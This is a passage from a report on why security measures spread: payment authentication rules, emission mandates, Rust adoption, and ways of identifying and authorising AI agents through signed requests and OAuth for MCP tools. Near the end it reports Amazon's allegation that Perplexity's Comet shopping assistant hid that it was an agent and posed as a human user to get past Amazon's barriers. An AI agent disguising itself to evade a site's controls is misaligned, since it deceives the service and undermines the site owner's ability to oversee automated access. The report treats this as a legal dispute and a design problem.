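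Bank transfers with strong authentication, by contrast, had higher fraud rates than those without. The EBA and ECB say this is because companies apply the check to larger and riskier transfers, which is probably part of the explanation. But more than half of the money lost to transfer fraud in 2024 came from criminals who manipulated the payer, and a customer who has been tricked into sending money will still pass the check. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, compared with 38% for cards. The EBA and ECB suspect that some banks treat every transfer with strong authentication as one the customer authorised. If so, the rule has partly protected banks from their customers' claims. According to Anderson, similar protection made European banks careless about cash machines.

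### Payments that fail

The rule also stops some honest customers. Forter's *PSD2* (2026) reports that one in six genuine European customers fails or abandons the check, as does one in four in Germany and Austria. Forter sells fraud-prevention services to online shops, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. The official reports count fraud in detail but contain much less about lost sales.

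Even a much lower figure would explain why shops were slow to volunteer. If banks check 28% of payments and one in six of those fails, about €47 of every €1,000 in online orders fails. The fall in fraud between June 2020 and April 2021 was worth about 60 cents per €1,000. Assuming a 10% profit margin, a shop that kept the whole saving would break even only if about seven in eight of the customers whose payments failed still bought from it some other way. This estimate is rough because it combines a seller's figure from 2026 with official figures from 2021. But customers who give up at one shop can buy from a rival, so going first was costly for any shop.

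### Rules that force technology

A mandate can make a measure easier to adopt. Economists call a rule "technology-forcing" if it requires something that industry doesn't yet know how to do. Equitable Growth (2016) describes the Clean Air Act of 1970 as probably the most famous American example. The Act required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later.

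California had begun with the opposite policy. In the 1960s it required no controls until several developers had shown that their devices could reach a set level at a reasonable cost. It eventually gave up this policy, which followed the theory that measures must become easier to adopt before they are required.

Nobody had much reason to develop the devices. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* quotes even Phil Myers, president of the automotive engineers' society, who wrote in 1970 that buyers wouldn't choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that regulation therefore had to shape the market. Smoke from cars poses the same externality problem as hijacked computers.

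Carmakers couldn't meet the standards by adjusting their engines, so in 1975 they introduced the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a metal coating where the harmful gases react to form safer ones. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the first version treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and a 1981 version also treated nitrogen oxides.

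It took longer than Congress had planned. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by the trade body for makers of emission controls, says that carmakers met interim standards by the mid-1970s while Congress and the regulator postponed the final ones. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* gives a less favorable account of the Act as a whole, citing missed standards and court disputes that delayed enforcement.

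It is less clear whether the mandate also made clean exhausts cheap. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports a surge of patents with each tightening of the standards, but patent numbers don't measure prices. The case is good evidence that a rule can bring a technology to market, but weaker evidence that it lowers the cost.

For it to work, a solution had to be achievable with a few years' engineering, and the law had to leave the method open, as the Act did and as the European payments regulation does.

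The regulator needed a way to grant more time without giving up the goal. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards, but only for one year, so carmakers had to keep working to meet them. Congress weakened part of the goal in 1977 by easing the limit on nitrogen oxides.

The regulator also had to find out for itself what was possible, since companies gain by saying that a standard can't be met. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how hard this was. A legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls since 1969, so the EPA had little common knowledge to draw on. Between 1972 and 1975 it ran its own technical assessments and held hearings. The EBA's reporting requirement did a similar job for payments with much less effort.

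### Did adoption have to get easier first?

The payments rule required less new technology than the Clean Air Act did. Text-message codes and banking apps already existed in 2019, and the problem was getting thousands of banks and millions of shops to connect them. No shop gained by supporting the two-factor check before its customers' cards could use it, and a bank that checked customers while its rivals didn't risked annoying them for nothing. A common deadline solves this kind of coordination problem better than a cheaper tool would. Readiness jumped in autumn 2020, as one would expect if the deadline was what solved it.

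So the tools became ready only after the mandate, which counts against the idea that a measure must become easy before it can be compulsory. Chrome's team also proposed its warnings before Let's Encrypt opened.

In June 2020, nine months after the rule became law, 73% of online card payments in the median country still broke it. Some of those payments could have gone through with a check or an exemption, but strict enforcement would still have blocked a large part of Europe's online shopping. In the toy model, a large enough penalty can override high adoption costs, and it hurts only the holdouts. In Europe it would also have hurt customers, and regulators weren't willing to do that. They waited until more than 90% of cards and shops were ready, even though most payments didn't yet comply. Waiting until companies were able to comply was a lower bar than Chrome's, which was that most page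 loads already used HTTPS.

Exemptions reduced the friction for shoppers, but if Forter's figure is even half right, many customers still fail the check years later. The rule is still in force despite this. Friction threatens a law less than it threatens a platform's own rule, because the law applies to every shop in the area.

Delay also caused problems. Britain postponed its deadline three times, and each time the companies that had prepared on schedule had spent money early for no advantage, while those that had not prepared gained another six months or more. If a regulator does this often enough, companies learn to ignore its deadlines. The EU set one new deadline, required companies to report their progress towards it and kept to it. In the median country, the share of payments that broke the rule fell from 60% to 11% in about four months.

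## Memory-safe programming languages

Nobody has made memory-safe languages compulsory the way Europe made two-factor checks compulsory for card payments, but some large software makers have adopted them anyway. In the first nine months of 2025, the Rust code that Google's developers had written for Android grew slightly faster than their C++ code. Because there are hardly any penalties for not using these languages, their adoption shows more clearly than that of HTTPS or 2FA how far a safety measure can spread on its own merits.

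### A read past the end of a buffer

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for some data. Suppose a visitor sends a server a word and its length, and the server repeats the word back. The visitor sends "hello", which the server stores in a buffer of five characters. The memory just after the buffer happens to hold another customer's PIN, 4921. In the language C, the reply might come from this loop, where n is the length that the visitor gave:

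```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    putchar(word[i]);
```

If n is 5, the server answers "hello". If the visitor falsely gives 9, the server answers "hello4921", because C doesn't check the position against the length of the buffer and the loop reads on into the neighbouring memory. Heartbleed, the bug that forced many sites to revoke their HTTPS certificates, was an error of this kind. Writing past the end of a buffer is often worse, because it may let an attacker take over the program.

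Rust stops the error in one of two ways. If a programmer asks for a fixed position outside the buffer, such as `word[8]`, the program won't compile, and the error message gives the length as 5 and the index as 8. If the position depends on what a visitor sends, it can't be checked in advance, so the compiler adds a check that runs each time the program uses it. If the position is outside the buffer, the program halts with an error instead of revealing the PIN. An attacker might still use this to crash the server, but would learn nothing.

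Rust also prevents a program from using memory it has already released. The compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use that memory after the owner has released it. Java and Kotlin provide similar protection by freeing unused memory while the program runs, which makes them less suitable for the lowest layers of an operating system.

Memory errors account for up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). The harm falls largely on the software's users, so its makers face the same externality problem as the owners of insecure PCs.

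### What Rust costs an adopter

The first obstacle to adoption is learning the language. It's FOSS notes that critics complain of a steep learning curve, and Rust's ownership rules reject some programs that an experienced C programmer knows to be correct. This gets easier with practice. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Google's reviewers got noticeably quicker with Rust between 2023 and 2024, and guesses that this was because the team had become more expert.

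Having to mix Rust with existing C and C++ also makes adoption harder. The Rust compiler can't check code in another language, so programmers have to put calls to it inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where they are responsible for some of the safety rules themselves. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. The work is easier when the new part is self-contained. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has switched to Rust for the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, each of which takes in a file and returns a result.

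Rust also needs a toolchain, the compiler and related tools that turn source code into programs a given processor can run. Rust's standard compiler relies on LLVM, a shared set of compiler parts that covers fewer old processors than GCC, the compiler long used for C on Linux. Even on common processors, Rust code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, depends on Rust features that could still change from one version to the next. Making them stable was still among the Rust project's goals in spring 2026, according to the Rust Blog (2026).

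Rewriting old code is the largest cost. Wallach (2026), in a keynote on a US research programme to automate this work, called full rewrites of old C software too expensive today. Rewrites can also introduce new bugs. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, switched to Rust versions of some basic commands, and a bug in them briefly caused breakage.

These problems affect some adopters much more than others. A large company that trains its staff and starts a new component has little trouble, but a volunteer who maintains twenty-year-old C code for a processor that Rust doesn't support faces all of them at once.

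### Android's record

Memory errors made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Google did this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and it left most of its old C and C++ in place. A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose a system contains 400 hidden memory errors, developers find and fix a quarter of them every year, and new code adds another 100. The total stays at 400, and developers find 100 a year. If all new code is then memory-safe, no new errors arrive, and the number found each year drops from 100 to 75, 56, 42, 32 and 24. By the sixth year it has fallen by about three quarters, even though the old code is still in C and C++.

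Android's count fell by about as much in the same time, but Android never stopped adding C++. In the code that Google's own developers wrote, C++ grew much faster than Rust until 2022, and the two grew at similar rates only in 2024, so Rust alone can't explain the whole fall. Some of the new code was in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and Google was strengthening its defences against memory errors in C and C++ over the same years. How hard researchers look for flaws also affects how many they find.

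In November 2025 Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ directly.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2 against about 1,000 | The C and C++ figure is historical, and the Rust code is younger |
| Changes that developers had to undo | About 4 times fewer, for medium and large changes | Teams may choose Rust for easier or more separate tasks |
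| Time in code review | About 25% less | The same |
| Rounds of revision per change | About 20% fewer | The same |

The first row rests on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release. One case is a small sample, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, Rust's rate would be about 1.1 flaws per million lines, some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

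A more serious problem for the comparison is that people have had decades to find flaws in C and C++ code, and much less time to search the new Rust code. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of hundreds of times, because the argument for changing only new code depends on most flaws being in new code.

Android's figures make it hard to believe that `unsafe` Rust is as dangerous as C, as some programmers suspect. If it were, the 4% of Android's Rust code in `unsafe` blocks, about 200,000 lines, should contain about 200 memory errors at the historical rate, but Google knows of only one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because the blocks switch off fewer checks than people think and reviewers look at them more closely.

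For the other three rows, Google compared changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. This partly addresses the concern that Rust attracts better programmers, but it doesn't control for the choice of task. A developer who fixes a twenty-year-old C++ component has to understand everything that depends on it, while someone who writes a new Rust service doesn't, and the second change would be easier to review in any language. Google's figures probably overstate what Rust itself contributes, but the fourfold difference in undone changes could be much overstated and Rust would still have an advantage.

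If even part of this gain is real, Rust has negative friction for a company that has already trained its staff and built its tools, and such a company would switch for speed alone. Google didn't know that at the start and adopted Rust for security. Adoption grew slowly from 2020 to 2022, then sped up as the tools and skills matured, with no outside penalty. This is what one would expect if friction had been holding adoption back.

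### Who has penalised C and C++

Almost nobody has made memory-safe languages mandatory. The US government came closest to setting a deadline in October 2024, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a list of bad practices for software makers. The agencies called it "dangerous" for a software maker not to have published a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for its existing products written in languages such as C and C++.

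A software maker could meet the deadline without rewriting any code, because the deadline is only for a roadmap. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists what a roadmap should contain, including phases with dates and outcomes, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, staff training and a plan for code from outside suppliers.

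The deadline carried no penalty, and CISA (2025) described the guidance as voluntary when it issued an updated version in January 2025. A voluntary deadline gave software makers little reason to do more than write a document. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, calls the guidance controversial and reports that people in the industry saw it as a possible first step towards making software companies legally liable for flaws. Liability would give makers the incentive that American banks had with cash machines, and it would let them choose the remedy.

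In its advice on new products, CISA objects to a new product line in C or C++ for critical infrastructure only where the manufacturer could readily use a memory-safe language instead. In June 2025, CISA and the National Security Agency followed with a guide to the obstacles adopters face and ways around them (CISA, 2025), so the agencies were trying to make adoption easier as well as pressing for it.

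The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers legally responsible for the security of products that contain software. It doesn't prescribe a programming language, so a company can still write its products in C++ if it can keep the code secure.

The strictest rules are those that software projects set for their own developers. Chromium has a "Rule of 2", under which a component may combine at most two of three risks: handling untrusted data, using an unsafe language and running with high privileges. Developers therefore can't use C++ to read web data in a privileged part of the browser. The Rust versions of the PNG, JSON and font readers make the rule easier to follow.

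Outsiders don't penalise C and C++, perhaps partly because users can't see what language a program is written in. Chrome could mark an HTTP page because the browser can detect how each page was sent. Labelling programs by language would be much harder for a phone or an app store, and most large programs mix several languages. Most existing low-level code is also still written in C or C++, so any penalty strong enough to matter would affect nearly everyone.

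### Debian's package manager

Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux on which Ubuntu and others build, is the clearest example of a gatekeeper requiring Rust. In October 2025 Julian Andres Klode, who maintains APT, the program that installs and updates Debian's software, announced that APT would require Rust from May 2026 at the earliest. Klode argued that the code that unpacks downloaded packages and checks their signatures would benefit greatly from memory safety (*Hard Rust requirements from May onward*, 2025). Errors in that code are especially dangerous because it handles files from the internet.

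The change would hurt people who rely on Debian's "ports" to unusual processors, many of them kept alive by enthusiasts, rather than APT's own developers. Four ports (alpha, hppa, m68k and sh4) had no working Rust compiler. The m68k family powered the early Apple Macintosh. Klode gave the ports' maintainers six months to get a Rust toolchain working or wind the port down.

A developer could meet GitHub's 2FA requirement in minutes, but a port maintainer facing this penalty had to help build a compiler. Boucher (2025), who maintains a project that connects Rust to GCC so that Rust can support processors LLVM doesn't cover, listed what m68k and alpha still lacked. The Rust compiler didn't even have a description of alpha's data layout. Boucher asked for volunteers and noted that much of the work required no compiler experience.

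John Paul Adrian Glaubitz, a Debian developer who works on these ports, replied that the ultimatum "doesn't really exist", because a port could keep using an older APT without Rust until a compiler was ready. That works for a while, but the port's maintainers then have to backport later security fixes by hand.

Another participant in the Debian thread objected on security grounds. Rust programs usually contain their own copies of the libraries they use, whereas C programs on Debian mostly share one copy. Debian can fix a flaw in a shared library by replacing one file, but to fix a flaw in a Rust library it has to rebuild every program that includes it. The critic wrote that people had known for a decade that Debian wasn't set up for this. The critic didn't dispute that Rust prevents memory errors, but the work of fixing all the other kinds of flaw falls on Debian's security team instead of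 on the programmers who choose Rust.

The requirement took effect on 1 May 2026, in a milder form than the announcement suggested. According to Debian's *apt_3.3.0_source.changes ACCEPTED into unstable* (2026), building APT now requires sqv, a signature checker written in Rust, but only on processors that support it, and builders can leave it out. These exceptions allowed the four ports to continue.

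Klode's other plan, to use Rust for unpacking packages, seems to have moved slowly. Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.6 Released with Security Fix for Download Verification Bypass* (2026) reports that in November 2026 APT's developers fixed two possible out-of-bounds accesses, one of them in the code that reads Debian packages. Klode wanted Rust to prevent this type of error, including in that code. But the most important fix in the same release changed how APT opens files, to close a hole that let a download escape verification. A memory-safe language wouldn't necessarily have prevented that hole.

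Later that month Klode added a new library to APT for reading and writing JSON, a common data format. It is written in modern C++, with attention to safety, and relies on an existing C library. The changes to Debian's *apt* waiting for release in early December list no new Rust code. Klode had a Rust toolchain available and had publicly argued for the language. Klode's notes don't explain the choice of C++, but APT is a C++ program, and adding more C++ to it is simple. The extra work of mixing languages may be enough to deter even someone who favours Rust.

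The deadline prompted people to work on the missing compilers, but they hadn't finished a year later. Glaubitz (April 2026) described two large obstacles in *Summary on what's blocking full Rust support on m68k*. Linux on m68k aligns data in memory to 16-bit boundaries, which breaks Rust and many other packages, and switching to 32 bits would break compatibility with the kernel. LLVM's support for m68k could also reach only nearby code and data, which isn't enough for larger Rust programs.

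By June, after developers had traced two bugs in LLVM, a program that printed a one-line greeting ran on m68k, according to a message that NetBSD (2026) archived. GCC's own Rust compiler was no closer to being ready, and its developers expected it to remain experimental throughout 2026. They joked in a message to the GCC mailing list that their goal for the year was to "mis-compile" the Linux kernel, meaning to compile it even though the result might not run correctly.

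### Making C and C++ safer where they are

Anyone who can't afford to switch languages can still reduce the harm from memory errors. The simplest way is to use a hardened version of the C++ standard library, which checks the position whenever a program reads from one of the library's containers and stops the program if the position is out of range. The programmer rebuilds the program with a different setting and changes little or no code. Google reported in 2024 that these checks slowed its services by an average of about 0.3%.

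But hardening wouldn't stop the loop that leaked the PIN, because that loop reads memory directly instead of through a library container. Length checks also don't stop a program from using memory it has already released.

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, argues for going further with "profiles". A profile is a set of rules, such as a ban on unchecked access to arrays, which a programmer turns on for part of a program and the compiler enforces. A company could tighten its code file by file and avoid most of the friction of adopting Rust, because it wouldn't have to retrain its staff, find a new toolchain or connect two languages. Sceptics doubt that a compiler can catch the misuse of released memory in ordinary C++, because the code doesn't state how long each piece of memory must last. Either programmers would have to add that information, which is a large part of the effort of learning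 Rust, or the rules would miss errors. The committee that sets the C++ standard left profiles out of its 2026 edition.

Google's experience gives some support to both sides. Vander Stoep writes that years of defences around C and C++ slowed programs and developers down and still gave too little assurance. Yet one of those defences, Android's memory allocator Scudo, would have stopped attackers from exploiting the single Rust flaw, an overflow in the image-reading program CrabbyAVIF. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible zones, so the overflow would have caused a crash. Google is working with phone makers to make Scudo mandatory on Android. This is easier to require than a new language because no one has to change their programs.

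### Translating old code with AI

If software could automatically translate C into good Rust, the largest obstacle to adoption would nearly disappear. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to attempt this. It combines analysis of a program's code, observation of the program as it runs, and large language models, and it aims to match the quality of a skilled Rust programmer's code. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results and publishes the benchmarks. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports that one group, from Wisconsin, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois, received $5 million.

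Converters already exist, but they don't make programs much safer. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* explains that tools such as c2rust produce verbose, `unsafe` Rust. In the PIN example, a literal translation of the loop keeps a bare memory address and a separate number n, puts both in an `unsafe` block and still leaks the PIN. Good Rust would use a type that stores the length together with the data, so the compiler could add its check. To write that, the translator has to work out which number in the C program is the true length of the buffer. The C programmer may have recorded this in another file, in a comment or nowhere.

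Language models are better at guessing such things, but Galois reports that, used alone, they produce code that doesn't compile, invent behaviour, and can't take in programs that are too long. Galois and its partners are therefore building two tools that go beyond plain conversion or plain AI rewriting. Galois sells this kind of work to the government, so it has a reason to stress the simpler methods' failures, but anyone can check the failures it lists by compiling the output.

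Invented behaviour is the hardest of the three to catch, because a program can compile and still behave differently from the original. Arvinte and Cornelius, who work on TRACTOR at Intel, are improving how a model generates Rust and testing at scale whether the translation behaves like the original. Such a test runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results, so it can miss differences on other inputs. For the server, a test that sends only correct lengths would pass both the leaking version and the safe one. If the test sends a false length, the correct translation must behave differently from the original, so someone has to decide which differences are bugs and which are repairs.

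AI has also had limited success with missing toolchains. Glaubitz used Google's Gemini to write a rough fix for the m68k limit in LLVM and reported several problems with the patch, including that it produced inefficient code suited to a related processor family rather than the original m68k.

Wallach argues for TRACTOR on the grounds that automatic, high-quality conversion would immediately and permanently improve security at minimal cost, and that open-source projects and defence contractors would be keen to use it. By the first test for telling friction from weak incentives, this would make friction the obstacle, since he assumes that the holdouts would switch if switching cost almost nothing. Wallach is promoting the programme, but Android's record makes his forecast plausible for large organisations. Volunteers would still have to maintain code in a language they may not know.

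### Proving old code safe

Another way to use AI is to keep the code in C and prove that it contains no memory errors. The developer states a property, for example that the server's loop never reads beyond the fifth character whatever length a visitor gives, and writes a proof that a program can check step by step. Unlike a test, which tries only some lengths, a proof covers every case included in the stated property. The loop above would have to be fixed before the property could be proved, because it can read beyond the fifth character.

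People have seldom written machine-checked proofs about software because they take so much expert time. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI reduces the expert time needed, and a model that sometimes errs is safe to use because the proof checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project.

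A proof may cover only a small test program built from a library, and only inputs up to a set size. A real application may call the library in ways the test program doesn't, or send it a larger input. A proof that the server's loop is safe for visitors who claim up to a thousand characters wouldn't cover a visitor who claims a million. Even so, attackers could search within those bounds forever and find nothing, which no amount of testing can guarantee.

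Proofs about C code avoid most of the frictions of adopting Rust, because the language, the toolchain and the connections to other code stay the same. But a proof may stop working when a programmer changes the code, and a person or a model then has to repair it, whereas the Rust compiler repeats its checks on every build. Proofs therefore suit old libraries that rarely change, while Rust suits new code, where Android found most of its gain.

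Galois, which also sells verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. It cites AI systems that have helped solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and have translated proofs that won Fields Medals, a top mathematics prize, into a form that software can check. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It recommends starting with small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, which is less risky, and having a definite plan for getting people to use the verified versions. It suggests other measures for larger programs and for organisations that need results sooner.

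## Identifying and authenticating AI agents

Adopting Rust takes a company a lot of effort at first but later speeds up its work. Identifying an AI agent can instead be easy at first and hurt the company later. An agent that shops or makes bookings can show which company runs it by adding three lines to each web request, but a site that recognises the agent can also turn it away.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant made by a company called Acme to move a dentist's appointment. Before allowing the change, the clinic needs to know which agent this is, for whom it acts and what it may do. Proof that the assistant comes from Acme wouldn't show that Ana asked for the change, and proof that she asked wouldn't show whether the assistant may also read her medical notes.

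### How agents get in today

Many agents authenticate with a shared key, a long password that a service issues and the agent sends with every request. Anyone who steals the key can reuse it, as with npm's stored tokens.

Other agents use the user's login. They work inside a browser where Ana has already signed in, so the clinic sees their actions as Ana's, and they can do everything Ana can, including cancelling every appointment.

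An agent can also pass for an ordinary visitor. Browsers identify themselves with a line of text called the User-Agent, but any program can send any text there. Some operators publish the internet addresses their agents use so that websites can recognize them. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that this works badly when the operator rents its machines from a cloud company, because the addresses belong to that company and little links them to the renter. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

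### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that wants agents to sign their requests. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote its draft protocol. In outline:

1. Acme creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
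2. Before the assistant contacts the clinic, it uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the name of the site and the page it wants.
3. It sends the request with three extra headers, which give the signature, the list of signed parts and the address of Acme's site.
4. The clinic's server fetches the public key from that address, unless it has a recent copy.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, and then applies whatever policy the clinic has chosen for Acme.

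The assistant's request might look like this:

```http
GET /appointments/times HTTP/1.1
Host: clinic.example
Signature-Agent: a1="https://acme.example"
Signature-Input: a1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="a1");created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;keyid="Zk3v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: a1=:m8Qx...:
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds, so this signature lasts five minutes. Anyone can write Acme's address in the first of the new headers, so the server can't trust the address until it has found the matching key there. The server can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

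The draft requires agents to sign little more than the site's name. A signature that covers only the name works for any page on that site until it expires, so someone who intercepted it could use it to make other requests. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours and that agents also sign the page and the type of request.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds Acme's key signed the request. Like an HTTPS certificate, it doesn't prove that Acme is honest, and Acme could drop a web address with a bad reputation and start again with another. It also doesn't show that Ana asked for anything, because the protocol deliberately leaves out users, permissions and delegation.

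In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that others could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact after an incident. A signed request, by contrast, may identify only Acme, because Acme can use the same key for every copy of its assistant.

### Delegated access through OAuth

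OAuth, a standard for giving an app limited access to an account, deals with the user and the permissions. It is what lets a photo-printing site read someone's online albums without learning the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI models to outside tools and data, uses OAuth for tools that run on remote servers. If Ana's calendar has an MCP server, the assistant gets access roughly as follows:

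1. The assistant contacts the server, which refuses and points it to a login service.
2. The assistant introduces itself to the login service, either by registering on the spot or by giving the address of a page that describes it.
3. It makes up a random secret and opens the login page in Ana's browser. Along with the permission it wants, such as reading the calendar, it sends a scrambled version of the secret.
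4. Ana logs in and agrees. The login service passes a one-time code back through the browser.
5. The assistant exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. The login service scrambles the secret and checks that the result matches the version it already has, so a thief who intercepts the code alone can't use it.
6. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the server checks that the token is meant for it, is still valid and covers the action.

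A request for one day's events then looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_events", "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-09"}}}
```

The server can now verify that Ana let some program read the calendar, and it can reject an attempt to delete an event. Identifying the program is harder, because any software can register under any name where registration is open. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with credentials for the agent, so that a site could check the user, the agent and the permissions together.

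The table compares the methods by what the site learns.

| Method | Which agent? | For whom? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Whoever holds the key | The key's owner | Whatever the key allows |
| Borrowed login | Unknown | The user, who seems to be acting in person | Everything the user may do |
| Ordinary-looking browser | Unknown | Unknown | Whatever any visitor may do |
| Signed request | The operator's web address | Unknown | The site decides |
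| OAuth | A name that may prove little | The user who agreed | What the user approved |

### How many tool servers check

The largest count comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without credentials. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

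The 40.55% somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers in a random sample that Zhou and colleagues checked were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses.

A newer and smaller audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found in August that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply 70%, but the samples differ, so the higher figure doesn't show that authentication got worse. The 380 include servers with fixed tokens, some of which were predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the audit counted 687 tools that advertised that they could run commands on the server's machine and required no login.

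Using OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample probably leans towards weaker servers, since the researchers had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls. Still, with an average of nearly three flaws per server, OAuth seems hard to implement correctly even for people who have chosen to use it.

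### Unfinished standards

Some of that difficulty comes from the MCP specification, which went through four versions between November 2024 and November 2025. The first had no authentication requirements, since most tools ran on the user's own computer. The second, in March 2025, made OAuth the required method for logins over the web and recommended that clients register automatically. The third added rules on finding the login service and checking which server a token is for. The fourth made automatic registration a fallback, only eight months after the second had recommended it to developers. None of the 2025 versions required a server to have a login.

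*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes a group that wanted its servers to work with Globus, a service scientists use to manage data and computing. The researchers found that handling OAuth tokens on hosted servers added too much complexity, so they ran the servers on the user's own machine. That was a reasonable way to stay secure, but it meant giving up a shared remote service.

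Signed requests are simpler to add. An operator needs a web domain, a key and a small file, and software can then do the rest, as it does with ACME for certificates. For a small operator, this is far cheaper than buying a block of internet addresses. Meunier and Major list eleven implementations for agents and three for servers. The protocol has no way to announce that a key is compromised, so after a theft the operator can only remove the key from the file and wait for every site's saved copy to expire.

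The standard is also late. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications for approval, but the group's current draft, its first, is dated 1 September. IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, a set of slides, records that the group's first meeting showed that the group had no clear view of its scope. The charter excludes end-user authentication and access to machine-only interfaces, so an agent that reads web pages and also calls MCP tools needs a different kind of credential for each.

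The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), outlines a possible project to show organisations how to identify agents and control their access with products they can already buy. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session scheduled for 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses. This suggests strong interest, but the concept paper is not binding, and a demonstration project would make adoption easier without penalising organisations that don't adopt.

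The payment networks moved sooner. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which gives a registered agent its own payment token in place of the customer's card number. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their requests to shops with the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. An agent maker can reuse much of the work across networks if they keep to that standard, but small operators will have to repeat it for every network if each adds its own registration and rules.

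### Amazon and the agents that don't announce themselves

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's account and buy things. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Mondaq reports that Amazon also alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling.

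Perplexity's Comet assistant is hard for Amazon to detect because it runs on the customer's computer. According to the appeals court's account, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon's servers receive requests from the customer's browser, as they would if the customer were clicking.

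On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Comet's assistant from Amazon, but the order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court overturned the order on 4 August.

The US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without permission. As *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains, the court held that Perplexity's assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the person accessing Amazon, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges.

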